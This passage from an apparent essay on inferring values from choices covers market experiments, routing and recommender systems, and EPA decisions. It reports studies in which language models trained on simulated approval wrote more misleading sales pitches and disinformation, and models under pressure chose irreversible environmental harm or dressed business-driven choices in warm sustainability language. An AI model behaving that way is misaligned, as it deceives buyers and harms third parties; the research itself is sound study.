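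In those experiments, the only way to avoid the harm was to refuse the money. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a laboratory market more like a shop, where firms could make a product cheaply, which cost an outsider money, or spend more to reduce that harm. Many Swiss consumers and firms kept choosing the more responsible product, and it sold at a higher price. An earlier version of the study, Bartling and Weber (2013), found that they still did so when sellers faced stronger competition and when consumers had limited information.

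A value learner needs evidence like the higher price, which shows buyers giving up money to spare somebody else. But the price may understate their concern. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) reports that the Swiss consumers made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often when they decided outside the market, although the difference was not significant in every analysis. The gap was slightly larger in a Chinese sample.

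Pollution usually spreads its harm over many people, so it matters whether buyers care less about diffuse harm. According to FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, a 2019 experiment confirmed that buyers and sellers show substantial concern for outsiders, and found that spreading the harm out made only a slight difference. That result is encouraging, but participants in a laboratory, unlike drivers at a petrol station, know exactly what harm each product does.

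### "If I don't sell, someone else will"

In the mouse and leprosy experiments, either trader could prevent the harm by refusing to deal. People in real markets seldom have that power. A passenger who turns down a cheap flight may free the seat for someone else, leaving emissions unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues call this the replacement logic and designed an experiment in Amsterdam to test it.

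Each market had five buyers and five sellers. Every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades earned the two traders a few euros between them, but the gains shrank to 20 cents by the last trades. In the first kind of market, each person could trade one unit. In the second, the market was three times larger and each person could trade three units. The third was the same size as the second, but any one person could trade all 15 units. A trader who held back in the first two markets reduced the number of donations lost, but in the third, other traders could make her trades instead.

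Ziegler and colleagues found that the volume of trade was 75.5% of what purely selfish traders would have reached in the first market, 78.3% in the second and 99% in the third. After the first 40%, each trade cost UNICEF more than it earned the traders. In the third market, 83% of participants tried to make trades with a joint gain of 20 cents, compared with 16% and 32% in the first two. But only 9% of the same people were willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents when they decided alone.

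Besides replacement, selection could explain the selfish results, because without limits, a few people who don't care about vaccines could do all the trading. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed markets of people whose concern for the donations was close to the median, and told the participants this. People in these markets traded about as much as those in the unrestricted ones, so selection was not needed to produce selfish results. Even in the original unrestricted markets, 72% of people with above-median concern tried to trade when the gains were smallest.

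The evidence on what traders were thinking is weaker. Those who expected more of the others to trade were more likely to trade themselves, as the replacement logic predicts. But these expectations did not correlate with their answers to a second question, about whether the next trade depended on their own behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues added a better test in the published version of *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, where they showed participants selected information from earlier sessions. Participants who expected more activity because of this information traded more.

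If a trader expects someone else to make the trade if she doesn't, the harm stops affecting her decision, as the neighbours' exhaust did for the 1,000 buyers, and we can learn very little from her trade about how much she cares. Outside the laboratory, other people usually replace only part of what one person gives up. When one driver buys less diesel, the price may fall slightly and others may buy a little more, but they are unlikely to burn every litre he saved.

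### Shared responsibility, competition and norms

A trade also needs two people's consent, so each might feel only half responsible for the harm. The one-round leprosy experiment is a fairly direct test of this, because two people received the money in both versions but only the market version had both of them decide. The two versions gave almost identical results. Ziegler and colleagues did find an effect in their single-unit market, where 89% of traders cancelled at least one donation for €1.50 or less over four rounds, compared with 59% of people deciding alone. To check whether shared responsibility could explain this, they counted only traders who accepted 75 cents or less, and most of the gap remained.

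These two experiments gave different results on whether a market with limited trading weakens concern at all, possibly because of their comparison groups. In Zurich, people deciding alone who took the money also earned some for someone else, which may have served as an excuse. In Amsterdam, they earned money only for themselves. Ziegler and colleagues defend their comparison as the more familiar choice, on which people are more likely to have clear moral views. But adding a market to this choice also changes how many people benefit, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of trading. The researchers also had not preregistered this analysis.

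Competition could reduce sellers' concern for third parties, since a seller who asks a high price for a mouse's life loses the sale to one who asks less. Falk and Szech found that prices fell sharply in markets with many traders, and took this as further evidence of moral decline. But sellers undercut one another in any competitive market, and Ziegler and colleagues cite later work by Matthias Sutter and others showing that prices can fall without any change in morals. A low price may therefore reflect what a seller had to accept to make a sale, and people who refused to trade don't affect it.

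People might also learn from others' trades that the harm is acceptable. To measure this, Ziegler and colleagues paid participants for guessing how most others would rate a choice. Participants judged cancelling a donation slightly more acceptable in a market than when deciding alone, but on average still somewhat inappropriate. The rating was about the same in all three kinds of market, so a change in the norm cannot explain why trade rose from 78% to 99%. That people traded despite this disapproval is hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment by Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, who found that people do not use the replacement excuse when a social norm marks the selfish act as immoral. Perhaps "somewhat inappropriate" is too mild a norm to stop people from trading.

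After trading in the two larger markets, participants badly underestimated how much the median participant valued the donations. They had watched others trade as if they didn't care about the donations and concluded that those people really didn't care. An AI system makes the same mistake if it naively infers people's values from a sales log.

There is some evidence that trading weakened the concern itself. Participants decided alone before and after the markets, while a comparison group decided alone throughout. The payment people required to cancel a donation started at an average of about €1.42 across the experiment. It fell by 6.5 cents in the comparison group, 9.5 cents after the single-unit market, and about 20 cents after each of the larger markets. Trading several units therefore seems to have reduced concern by about a tenth beyond the effect of repetition. This is far too little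 to explain the behaviour in the unrestricted market, most of which must come from the situation people were in.

Nobody knows whether even this small change lasts, because the second measurement came within the same session. *On our reading list* (2013), a post about the mouse experiment on the law blog Legal Planet, similarly notes that the phrase "markets erode morals" suggests a permanent effect, which the experiment could not establish. It also reports Falk and Szech's argument that they may have underestimated the effect of markets, because even the people deciding alone were thinking about money.

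### From the laboratory to the supermarket

Most participants were European students, and the sums were small. Someone who gives up €10 to save a mouse might not give up a month's wages for cleaner air. The harm was also unusually visible, because Ziegler and colleagues reminded traders of the consequences after every trade, whereas drivers get no such reminder when they buy petrol. Both points suggest that people may show less concern for third parties in ordinary markets than in these experiments. However, participants showed concern for third parties in every experiment, even though the harms were quite different. Ziegler and colleagues also cite work by Dirk Engelmann and others in which behaviour in laboratory markets correlated with the real choices it was meant to represent.

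The German supermarket chain Penny ran something closer to a field test. For a week in the summer of 2023, it added estimated environmental costs to the prices of nine products in all 2,150 of its stores, according to Robertz and Krämer's *PENNY project "True costs 2023" analysed*. The estimates covered greenhouse gases, particulates, fertilisers and pesticides, among other things. The broadcaster DW reports that the price of a vegan schnitzel rose by 5%, that of an organic fruit yoghurt rose by 31%, and that of a conventional Maasdam cheese almost doubled. Sales fell less than expected, according to Trade Magazin's *Penny's "True Cost" campaign*, but the researchers still concluded that the surcharge was too expensive for most customers, according to Zukunft des Einkaufens' *Kampagne „Wahre Preise“ bei Penny*.

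Sales may have held up because shoppers were willing to pay for the environment, but we can't tell from the campaign. Penny raised prices in every store at once, so there were no unaffected Penny stores to compare them with, and the publicity may have changed sales too. Even with comparison stores, a shopper who stopped buying the cheese may have been responding to the price or to the harm, because the campaign changed what she knew about both at the same time. A shopper who kept buying it did not prevent any pollution by paying more, although Penny donated the €375,000 it raised. To separate the two motives, a supermarket could show the environmental cost in some stores without charging it, and charge it in others without explaining why.

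### Which setting should a learner trust?

Suppose a learner used the Amsterdam data to estimate harm weights, counting each lost donation as €1.50 of harm. When participants decided alone, they required €1.42 on average to cancel a donation, which gives a weight of about 0.95. In the unrestricted market, most of them tried to trade for 20 cents or less, which gives a weight of at most about 0.13. Averaging the two weights would not resolve the difference, because the result would depend on how many records the learner had from each setting, and sales logs are much easier to get.

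The higher figure may overstate how much people care about the harm, because people deciding alone may be generous partly to look good, to themselves or to the experimenter. *Eliciting Moral Preferences* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2022) studied choices about life-saving donations and found that the size of this effect depends on how the experimenter asks the question and on who can see the answer. Income also affects choices. When Bartling, Valero and Weber gave consumers in a laboratory market more money to spend, a larger share of their purchases went to the responsible product. A learner could therefore estimate a higher harm weight for someone after a pay rise, even if her values had not changed.

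A learner can correct for some of this if it has information about how each setting works. If a trader expected someone else to make the trade if she refused, the learner could treat her trade as almost no evidence about her concern for third parties and keep its prior. But it would need data on her expectations, which a sales log doesn't include. It would also need a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, about whether her choices in the market or her choices alone better reflect her values.

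One reasonable basis for choosing is the decision the system will make. If it sets delivery routes for a whole city, no other driver will step in to cause the pollution it avoids. Its position resembles that of a person deciding alone, so harm weights from a market where everyone was replaceable would be a poor guide. If it sets one airline's timetable, however, a rival may well fly a route that it drops. It would then have some reason to lower its estimate of how much harm it can prevent, but not the value it places on preventing harm.

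## What systems trained on routes, clicks, purchases and sales have learned

### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how a Google team used IRL to build a routing system that learns from drivers across the world's road network. The team treated each road segment as a situation and each turn as an action, which gave about 200 million situations. It then searched for rewards that would explain 110 million trips people had made with the app's navigation running.

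The team lists six road features: predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. None represents emissions, noise or the people who live along the road, though the team does not claim the list is complete.

The abstract reports a 16–24% improvement in "route quality", meaning how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the driver took. For car trips worldwide, exact matches rose from about 43% under Google's hand-tuned rules to about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which the team tested in a smaller set of cities, they rose from about 45% to 56%. The team's other two measures also compare the system with what drivers did, so none of the three would change if the new routes sent more traffic past a school.

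The harm weight in this system may not be zero, whereas the retailer's was zero by construction because it had no column for soot. The largest model has 360 million parameters, including one for every road segment, and these segment parameters can pick up things that no feature records. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate always stands open. This made a long, narrow detour look better. The trips showed that people preferred the gated road, so the model learned a bonus for that segment that cancelled the error. If enough drivers avoided a street because it passes a school, the model could learn to avoid it too, without any data about schools.

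But the model can learn only as much consideration as drivers show, and if many of them cut through a housing estate, it would learn to favour that route. The training method also acts like a prior centred on zero for each segment's separate weight, so the weight stays near zero unless the trip data support a different value.

Because drivers pay for their fuel, the learned reward probably discourages some emissions too, though not when time and fuel conflict, for instance if a motorway is quicker but much longer. (Google Maps can also suggest fuel-efficient routes, but for those it uses a separate estimate of fuel consumption.)

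The drivers in the data were already using navigation, and many presumably took the route the app suggested. Some of what the model learned as their preferences may therefore have been Google's earlier judgement about routes. The team accepts that the system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users really want, but attributes this to noisy and inefficient trips in the data.

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, earlier used a related method on taxi journeys in Shanghai. Their model predicted routes better than conventional economic models did, even to destinations absent from the training data. They write that route choice models can forecast traffic and potentially guide the design of better urban infrastructure. Taxi data may be enough to forecast how many taxis would use a new bridge, but not to decide whether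 to build it, because they contain no information about the people who would live beside it.

### Recipe ratings and shopping sessions

To judge whether a recommender's suggestions are good for the climate, a researcher needs a carbon footprint for every item. Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues (2025) could not find a dataset with both footprints and user ratings, so they made one from the recipe website Food.com for *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation*. It contains 32,093 users, 5,605 recipes and about 247,500 ratings from 0 to 5.

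Kalisvaart and colleagues used the weight of each recipe's ingredients to add up the greenhouse gases from producing them. They then converted the total into a greenness score from 0 to 5, with 5 the greenest. The footprints are rough. For example, the calculation skips ingredients used in quantities below 50 grams and uses one figure for beef regardless of where the cattle were raised. The researchers say the figures are good enough to compare recipes but not to give a precise footprint.

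They trained seven recommendation algorithms to predict ratings, without giving them the greenness scores. Each algorithm then put recipes in order of predicted rating, and the researchers measured how green the top of the list was:

list greenness = sum of (2^g − 1) / log₂(position + 1), divided by the same sum for the greenest possible list

Here g is a recipe's greenness score. At the top of the list, a recipe with a score of 5 contributes 31 points, one with a score of 3 contributes 7, and one with a score of 1 contributes 1. Lower positions count for less, with third place counting half as much as first. The greenest possible list scores 1, but even the worst order scores above 0. For example, a list of three recipes with greenness scores of 5, 3 and 1 gets 0.58 when it ranks them from least to most green. The result therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a random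 order.

With lists of ten recipes, a random order scored 0.47 for greenness and the seven algorithms scored between 0.47 and 0.49. The algorithms were much better than chance at what they were trained for. On a similar scale for accuracy, a random order scored 0.86 and the best algorithm 0.97. They had learned to be indifferent to the climate. They had not acquired a taste for pollution, and if anything most of their lists were very slightly greener than chance. (Longer lists scored higher for greenness, but so did longer random lists, so this tells us about the measure and not about the algorithms.)

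The indifference came from the data. Recipes with large footprints got much the same ratings as recipes with small ones, so the footprint does not help an algorithm predict ratings. The argument about missing harm weights predicts this result.

The cooks may still have cared about the climate. The original data had no footprints, and estimating them took the researchers a good deal of work, so most users probably had only a vague idea which recipes were worse. Even a user who knew might reasonably think a star rating should reflect how the dish turned out. Her choice of what to cook would be better evidence of whether she cared. Most users did engage mainly with low-footprint recipes, but most of the recipes had low footprints anyway.

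The experiment also suggests that a system's ignoring a harm makes it worse only if the harm comes with something the system optimizes for. Higher-rated recipes on Food.com were no worse for the climate than the others, so an algorithm could optimize for ratings without doing more climate damage than a random list. In the example of the 1,000 buyers, by contrast, the new manufacturing process was cheaper precisely when it did more harm. Kalisvaart and colleagues had no price data, so their experiment could not test a conflict between price and harm.

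They also tried a simple correction, which sorts the recipes again by a mixture of predicted rating and greenness. In one version, the mixture was:

score = 0.6 × predicted rating + 0.4 × greenness

One extra point of greenness therefore makes up for two thirds of a star. For lists of 20 recipes from SVD, a standard algorithm that looks for hidden patterns in who liked what, this weighting raised greenness by 72.6%, from 0.53 to about 0.91, and reduced accuracy by only 2.7%.

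The 2.7% loss of accuracy is more significant than it looks. SVD's accuracy on these lists was 0.95, but a random order scored 0.86, largely because 77% of the ratings in the test were fives. The correction therefore gave up more than a quarter of SVD's advantage over random. That loss may still be worthwhile. But Kalisvaart and colleagues warn that the combination of high ratings and low footprints made it easy to find greener recipes that users also liked, and this may not be true of other products.

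Nobody cooked from the re-sorted lists, so we don't know from this experiment whether people would have followed them. Kalisvaart and colleagues cite a study of recommendations for a tablet computer, in which people were less keen on green products when the advice came from an AI. But users who care about the climate might rate the greener suggestions higher if they knew why they were getting them.

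Many online shops learn from what customers click on during a visit instead of from star ratings. *LLMGreenRec* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that these recommenders put green products at a disadvantage because they aim for quick sales and favour items that are already popular, while sustainable products often come from small firms that few shoppers have heard of. If so, a green product could remain hidden, because shoppers don't click on products they don't see, and the system learns from clicks which products to show. This seems plausible, but the paper presents it as motivation and cites no measurement of it.

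In a survey of 19,000 consumers by the consultancy BCG, up to 80% said they think about sustainability in their daily purchases, but only 1–7% had changed what they buy. A recommender trained on sales would have data on those changed purchases but not on the concerns of the rest. Leaving out those concerns might be correct if people mentioned them only to be polite to the interviewer, but some may have looked for a greener product and given up.

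Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is a group of language-model agents that read a shopping session, look for signs that the shopper wants something green, and promote suitable products. The agents improve their own instructions by checking them against past sessions. A session counts as an error if the product the shopper chose ranks too low, for example outside the top ten, so success still means matching what people chose in an ordinary shop. If a shopper wanted recycled paper, couldn't find any and settled for the usual brand, ranking the recycled paper first and leaving the usual brand out of the top ten would count as an error.

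### Sales pitches and social media posts

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among existing products, a language model can make up new things to say about them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when such a model learns from simulated customers' reactions. They used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions of electronics from Amazon. A model wrote two sales pitches for each product, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who said what they thought of the pitches and which one they preferred.

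In one version, El and Zou trained the model to produce the pitches that most customers had preferred. In the other, the model also learned to predict what customers had thought of each pitch. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

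| Model | Training | Sales won above an even 50% (percentage points) | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Preferred pitches | 6.26 | 2.41% |
| Llama | Preferred pitches and customers' thoughts | 5.93 | 2.60% |
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Preferred pitches | 0.08 | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Preferred pitches and customers' thoughts | 0.52 | 1.27% |

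El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. One version raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while another raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

The 14.0% rise is also from a very low base and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou tested 1,024 products, so if each model wrote one pitch per product, the number of misleading pitches went from about 23 to about 27, which could easily be chance. They ran the check three times and got similar results, but this shows only that GPT-4o was consistent, not that the result would hold for another thousand products.

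Qwen's misleading pitches increased by 40–57%, again from a low base, but its sales barely rose, so it did not learn to sell much more by misleading buyers.

The evidence from social media is stronger. El and Zou trained the same models to write posts about news stories that simulated users would prefer. When Qwen learned from users' thoughts as well as their choices, its win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. That would be roughly 17 posts in the test before training and 49 after, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. One of the posts written after training raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80. Llama also won more contests after the same training, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training a model on an audience's approval can therefore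 make it much less truthful, but does not always.

The simulated customers seem to have been a reasonable stand-in for people in one respect. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the untrained version, the participants preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

This kind of feedback might reward a false claim because the customers only read the pitches. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The customers never received the case, so they could not find out and object. A real shop would get some returns and angry reviews, which would supply part of the missing information.

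El and Zou's experiment is relevant because the customers approved of the pitch before its harm appeared, much as a driver buys diesel before anybody breathes the exhaust. But it did not measure environmental harm, and the main victim of a misleading pitch is the buyer, who is a party to the sale and can complain to the shop later.

### Environmental concern learned from text

Language models first learn from enormous amounts of text rather than from sales records, and in that text people campaign against polluted air, grieve over lost wetlands and explain the greenhouse effect. A shopping assistant built on a language model may therefore already have some tendency to avoid environmental harm before it is trained on any purchase data. The argument applies most directly to systems that learn their values from choices alone.

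A designer can use what a language model has learned from text to fill gaps in purchase data. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) asks a language model to guess a shopper's preferences when there are no past choices to learn from. In one example, the model estimates how many extra dollars an American aged 25–34, who recycles at home and never buys beer, would pay for a six-pack with a label about lower carbon emissions, water use or landfill. A Bayesian learner could use these estimates as its prior, which might be much better than a prior centred on zero.

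An estimate of what a shopper would pay for a carbon label does not measure the damage the carbon does. Someone who never buys beer might well pay nothing for a carbon label on it, however worried she is about the climate.

Researchers can also ask a model about its own values. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) puts 11 questions about willingness to pay to a range of models, covering carbon dioxide, nitrogen and phosphorus emissions, fresh water and ecosystems. For the three kinds of emissions, it asks separately about their economic cost and about how much it "should" cost to avoid them. The distinction is useful because a model could reproduce the standard estimate of a harm without giving it any weight in a decision. As in any survey, though, a model can give a high figure without having to pay it.

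### What AI agents buy

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) gives a more direct test by making models choose between a lower price and a smaller footprint. Six language models and a group of people chose among four flights, the greenest of which was more expensive. People picked the greenest flight 28% of the time. Llama 3 and Claude 3 picked it about half the time, and the other four models picked it 0% to 17% of the time.

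Four of the six models were less green than people, so learning from text did not make every model greener, though it did not make them all indifferent either. These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

The study also included a choice between a $50 fruit basket from a local farmers' market and a $45 one from a chain store. Claude 3 chose the farmers' market every time and people chose it 76% of the time, but none of the other five models chose it more than 5% of the time. Llama 3 was one of those five, although it had been more willing than people to pay for a greener flight. (Local food is not always greener, so the two tasks may not measure the same concern.) It is therefore risky to assume that a model's harm weight for one kind of purchase holds for another.

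If many people delegate their shopping, differences like these will affect what gets sold. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) gave shopping agents the same assortment of products and found that the products' market shares varied greatly from model to model. A shopper who switches assistants could therefore change her environmental footprint even though her preferences stay the same. The sales records would list the purchases as hers, and a system trained on them would treat the assistant's choices as evidence of her preferences.

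Sellers can influence the agents too. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reviews experiments in which prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive texts caused large, predictable shifts in agents' choices. It aims to measure such influence in money by making a seller's cue compete directly with the price. The same method could show how much more an agent will pay for a smaller footprint, and whether it will pay as much for a vague phrase like "eco-friendly" as for a verified figure.

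Measurements of this kind need care because changing a price can also change what a model assumes about the product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites evidence that models adjust their guesses about details missing from the prompt, such as the prices of competing products. An agent that picks the more expensive flight may therefore be paying for a smaller environmental footprint, or it may have assumed that the flight has better seats.

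### Whether the concern holds under pressure

Most current models choose the environmentally sound option when no one pushes them toward another answer. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested how pressure affects that choice. They used AI to help write operational decisions in which at least one option benefits everyone and at least one does irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They then presented the same decisions with increasing pressure to put the short-term gain first.

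The table shows how often Qwen3-30B chose the irreversible option in the 22 scenarios that had one. It covers the model as released and after Northen and Wang trained it further on documents about decisions that were good for people, nature and AI systems together.

| Pressure on the model | As released | Lightest further training | Heaviest further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
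| A performance target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One metric is the only goal | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to decommission the model | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Maximum | 17 | 1 | 7 |

The released model stopped showing concern for the environment in most scenarios at the two highest levels of pressure. The level closest to the situation in the thesis, where a system treats a learned reward as complete, is the one that tells the model to treat one metric as its only goal. At that level, the model still avoided irreversible harm in 20 of the 22 scenarios. Its behavior seems to reflect the possibility that an operator who names a single metric may still not want an ecosystem destroyed for it. The model's behavior changed greatly only when it was told to ignore side effects.

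A model that follows that instruction is arguably doing its job. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it has direct alignment but lacks social alignment. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that gives little weight to nature from one that gives it a fair amount of weight but gives more to obedience, though the result is the same for anyone who depends on the ecosystem.

In the main test, the model had to choose an option almost immediately. When it could write out an answer first, the released version chose the irreversible option in 4 of the 22 scenarios without pressure and in 20 at maximum pressure. Writing first did not help, at least in this format, though about half of the answers were cut off and the researchers had to force a choice.

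Northen and Wang also added an instruction to use warm language about sustainability but base the decision on the business figures. The released model then chose the irreversible option in 20 of the 22 scenarios with no other pressure, while the lightly trained one did so in only 2. A customer would have found plenty of concern for nature in the released model's answers, which is a good reason to judge these systems by their decisions.

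Further training helped a great deal, but the heaviest training produced a less robust model than the lightest. This surprised Northen and Wang, who can't yet explain it. The trained models went ahead in all 16 scenarios where that was the right decision, such as treating a crop pest, so they had not simply learned to refuse.

Northen and Wang also tested 21 models that are available to developers. The rate of irreversible choices, averaged over the levels of pressure, ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 to 93%, so the weakness is common but not universal among current models. Northen and Wang note that Claude models helped write the scenarios, which may have given other Claude models an advantage.

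Their numbers are less precise than they look. They ran each test once, on 22 unpublished scenarios, and some of the models are their own. Changing only the version of the software that runs the released Qwen model lowered its average rate from 25% to about 20%. A gap as wide as 0 versus 17 scenarios is probably real, but small differences between models may not be.

All this pressure came from instructions, which leave the model unchanged, whereas El and Zou's experiment applied pressure through training. Neither experiment shows how much environmental concern a language model would keep after long training on sales data. One way to find out would be to take a model that does well on Northen and Wang's scenarios, train it to maximise a shop's revenue in a market where the cheaper products do more damage, and then give it the same scenarios again.

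## Learning from the decisions of governments and companies

A value learner might do better to study public decisions than market choices. A driver who buys diesel need not think about the strangers who breathe the exhaust, but an environmental regulator has a duty to consider them. When an agency bans a pesticide or moves a road away from a village, it burdens some people to spare others harm. The burdens it is willing to impose are evidence of how much weight it gives that harm.

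Economists have studied such evidence for half a century. In 1965, a graduate student at Berkeley asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help with thesis data on where California's highway department had put its freeways, according to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1975) describes a method for finding a rule that the agency behaves as if it were following. Many people contribute to a route, and none of them has to hold the values it implies. McFadden (1976), under the same title, uses the freeway data to test what kind of cost-benefit calculation the agency made, what value it implicitly put on indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics affected its choices.

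Suppose one route costs $10 million more than another but spares 100 homes. If the agency picks the dearer route about half the time when it faces such a pair, it acts as if sparing a home were worth $100,000. With many decisions, a researcher can fit a choice model, either the logit rule or its close relative the probit, which assumes that the unobserved influences follow a normal distribution:

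P(agency acts) = F(a × harm avoided − b × cost + other considerations)

Here F converts a score into a probability, and a/b is the implied price of a unit of harm.

### The implied value of a cancer case

*The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) applied this method to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The paper covers the EPA's decisions on 19 pesticides that cause cancer in laboratory animals and whose reviews the agency completed between 1975 and 1989. The EPA decided separately for each food crop, which gave 245 decisions, and it banned the pesticide in 96 of them. The law required the EPA to weigh risks against benefits, so its officials were supposed to make the trade-off that a value learner needs to observe.

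The researchers measured a pesticide's benefits as growers' losses in the first year after a ban, and its risks as the lifetime chance of cancer for people who apply it, mix it or eat the treated food. Higher risk to applicators made the EPA more likely to ban a pesticide, and an extra $1 million in growers' losses made a ban about one percentage point less likely.

In the model with the most variables, the EPA acted as if cutting every applicator's lifetime risk by one in a million were worth about $10,000 a year. Cropper and colleagues assumed that 10,000 people apply each pesticide over working lives of 35 years, so such a cut would prevent one cancer every 3,500 years. The implied value of preventing one is therefore about $35 million. The EPA implicitly valued the same cut in consumers' risk at about $180,000 a year. But with 210 million people eating the food over lives of 70 years,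 that cut would prevent three cancers a year, so the implied value of preventing one is only about $60,000.

An applicator's cancer thus counted nearly 600 times as much as a consumer's. Cropper and colleagues suggest that the EPA was especially concerned about large risks to individuals, and that applicators are easier to identify than 200 million consumers. They also note that officials may not have believed the estimates for consumers, which assumed that every acre was sprayed and that residues stayed at the legal maximum. In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper (1996) give the example of macadamia nuts and almonds sprayed with the fungicide benomyl, which the EPA estimated caused 200 cancers a year each. An official who thought these estimates absurd might allow the spraying even if she cared a great deal about consumers. An AI system learning from her decision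 has to separate her values from her beliefs, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed it cannot do from observations alone.

The $35 million figure is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from zero to over $70 million, and it assumes 10,000 applicators. Cropper and colleagues put the real number at a few dozen to a few thousand, depending on the crop. With 2,000 applicators, the same decisions would imply nearly $180 million. The consumer figure comes from an effect that was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the model.

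Van Houtven and Cropper found that the EPA was less likely to ban a pesticide when it had no estimate of the risk to consumers. They infer that the agency bore the burden of proving that a risk existed. An AI system that inferred values directly from these decisions could easily mistake missing toxicology data for a lack of concern about consumers.

### Lobbying and votes

Anyone could comment on proposed pesticide decisions. Environmental groups commented on 49% of them, academics on 28% and growers' organisations on 10%. Cropper and colleagues found that comments from environmental groups raised the chance of a ban by about twice as much as comments from growers lowered it. But academics seem to have mostly sided with the growers, and together their comments outweighed those from environmental groups.

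Subtracting the effect of lobbying from an agency's decisions could remove some of the values a learner is meant to learn, because some lobbying gives the agency information about real harms and costs, although some only reflects who is well organised. Danger to marine life made a ban significantly more likely only in the version of the model that left comments out. Environmental groups were more likely to comment when a pesticide endangered marine life, so concern for fish may have reached the EPA through their comments. The size of growers' losses likewise affected whether growers commented.

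A lack of comments is hard to interpret too. No environmental group commented on any of these decisions while Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee widely seen as unsympathetic to environmentalists, ran the EPA. Cropper and colleagues suggest that the groups thought commenting was futile.

Elected planners also have to consider votes. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* studies California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum. Support was higher where people stood to gain more from the line. The study compares the planned network with alternatives and infers that the planners cared strongly about political support. A design that ignored politics would have put stations nearer to the dense metropolitan areas, where votes were harder to sway. A learner that left votes out of its model could conclude that the planners especially valued travellers from smaller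 places.

Some agencies' decisions follow no clear rule. *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities* (Fridstrom and Elvik, 1997) examined how regional officials in Norway ranked competing road projects. Costs and benefits had a statistically detectable but marginal influence, costs more than benefits, and the paper's models explained only a fairly small share of the rankings. One can still calculate an implied price from such data, but it is weak evidence of how the officials decided.

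### Laws about what an agency may weigh

Van Houtven and Cropper extended the pesticide study to 39 asbestos products and to 40 sources of toxic air pollutants, such as benzene leaks and uranium mines. The table gives the implied values in 1989 dollars. (They used a slightly different model for pesticides, which is partly why the figure is above $35 million.)

| EPA decisions | Could the EPA legally weigh costs? | Implied value of preventing one cancer |
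|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, risk to applicators | Yes | $52 million |
| Asbestos products | Yes | $49 million |
| Toxic air pollutants, before a 1987 ruling | No | $16 million |
| Toxic air pollutants, after the ruling | No | $194 million |

A price can fit a set of decisions even when some of them seem to contradict it, as the EPA's asbestos decisions show. The EPA banned asbestos in one kind of brake lining, at a cost of $100,000 per cancer prevented, and allowed it in diaphragms, where a ban would have cost over $10 billion per cancer. But it also banned asbestos in automatic transmission components, at $500 million per cancer, and allowed it in packing, where a ban would have cost $43 million per cancer. The transmission ban cost only $200,000 in total and would have prevented almost no cancers, so little was at stake and small unobserved influences could have decided it. This decision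 therefore has little effect on the estimate, despite its high cost per cancer.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to set limits on toxic air pollutants that protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". It did not allow the agency to consider costs, but the agency's decisions show that it considered them anyway. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could consider costs only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

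After the ruling, the implied value of preventing a cancer rose twelvefold, though officials had not come to care twelve times as much about cancer. The implied value is the weight on cancer divided by the weight on cost, so it can grow without limit as the weight on cost approaches zero. Van Houtven and Cropper could not rule out that this weight was zero after 1987. A learner that pooled all the decisions without knowing about the lawsuit would get $153 million, which describes neither period.

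Other laws distort the record in the opposite direction. Under the Clean Water Act, which is intended to clean up rivers, the EPA must consider costs but not benefits when it sets limits on discharges. If the EPA complies, the harm from a discharge will not affect the limit, and a learner would infer a harm weight of zero.

Courts can also reverse a decision after it has entered the record. An appeals court overturned the asbestos ban, partly because it thought the EPA had given too little weight to costs. An AI system learning from this record would have to choose between the agency's weighting of costs and the court's.

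### Budgets for popular animals

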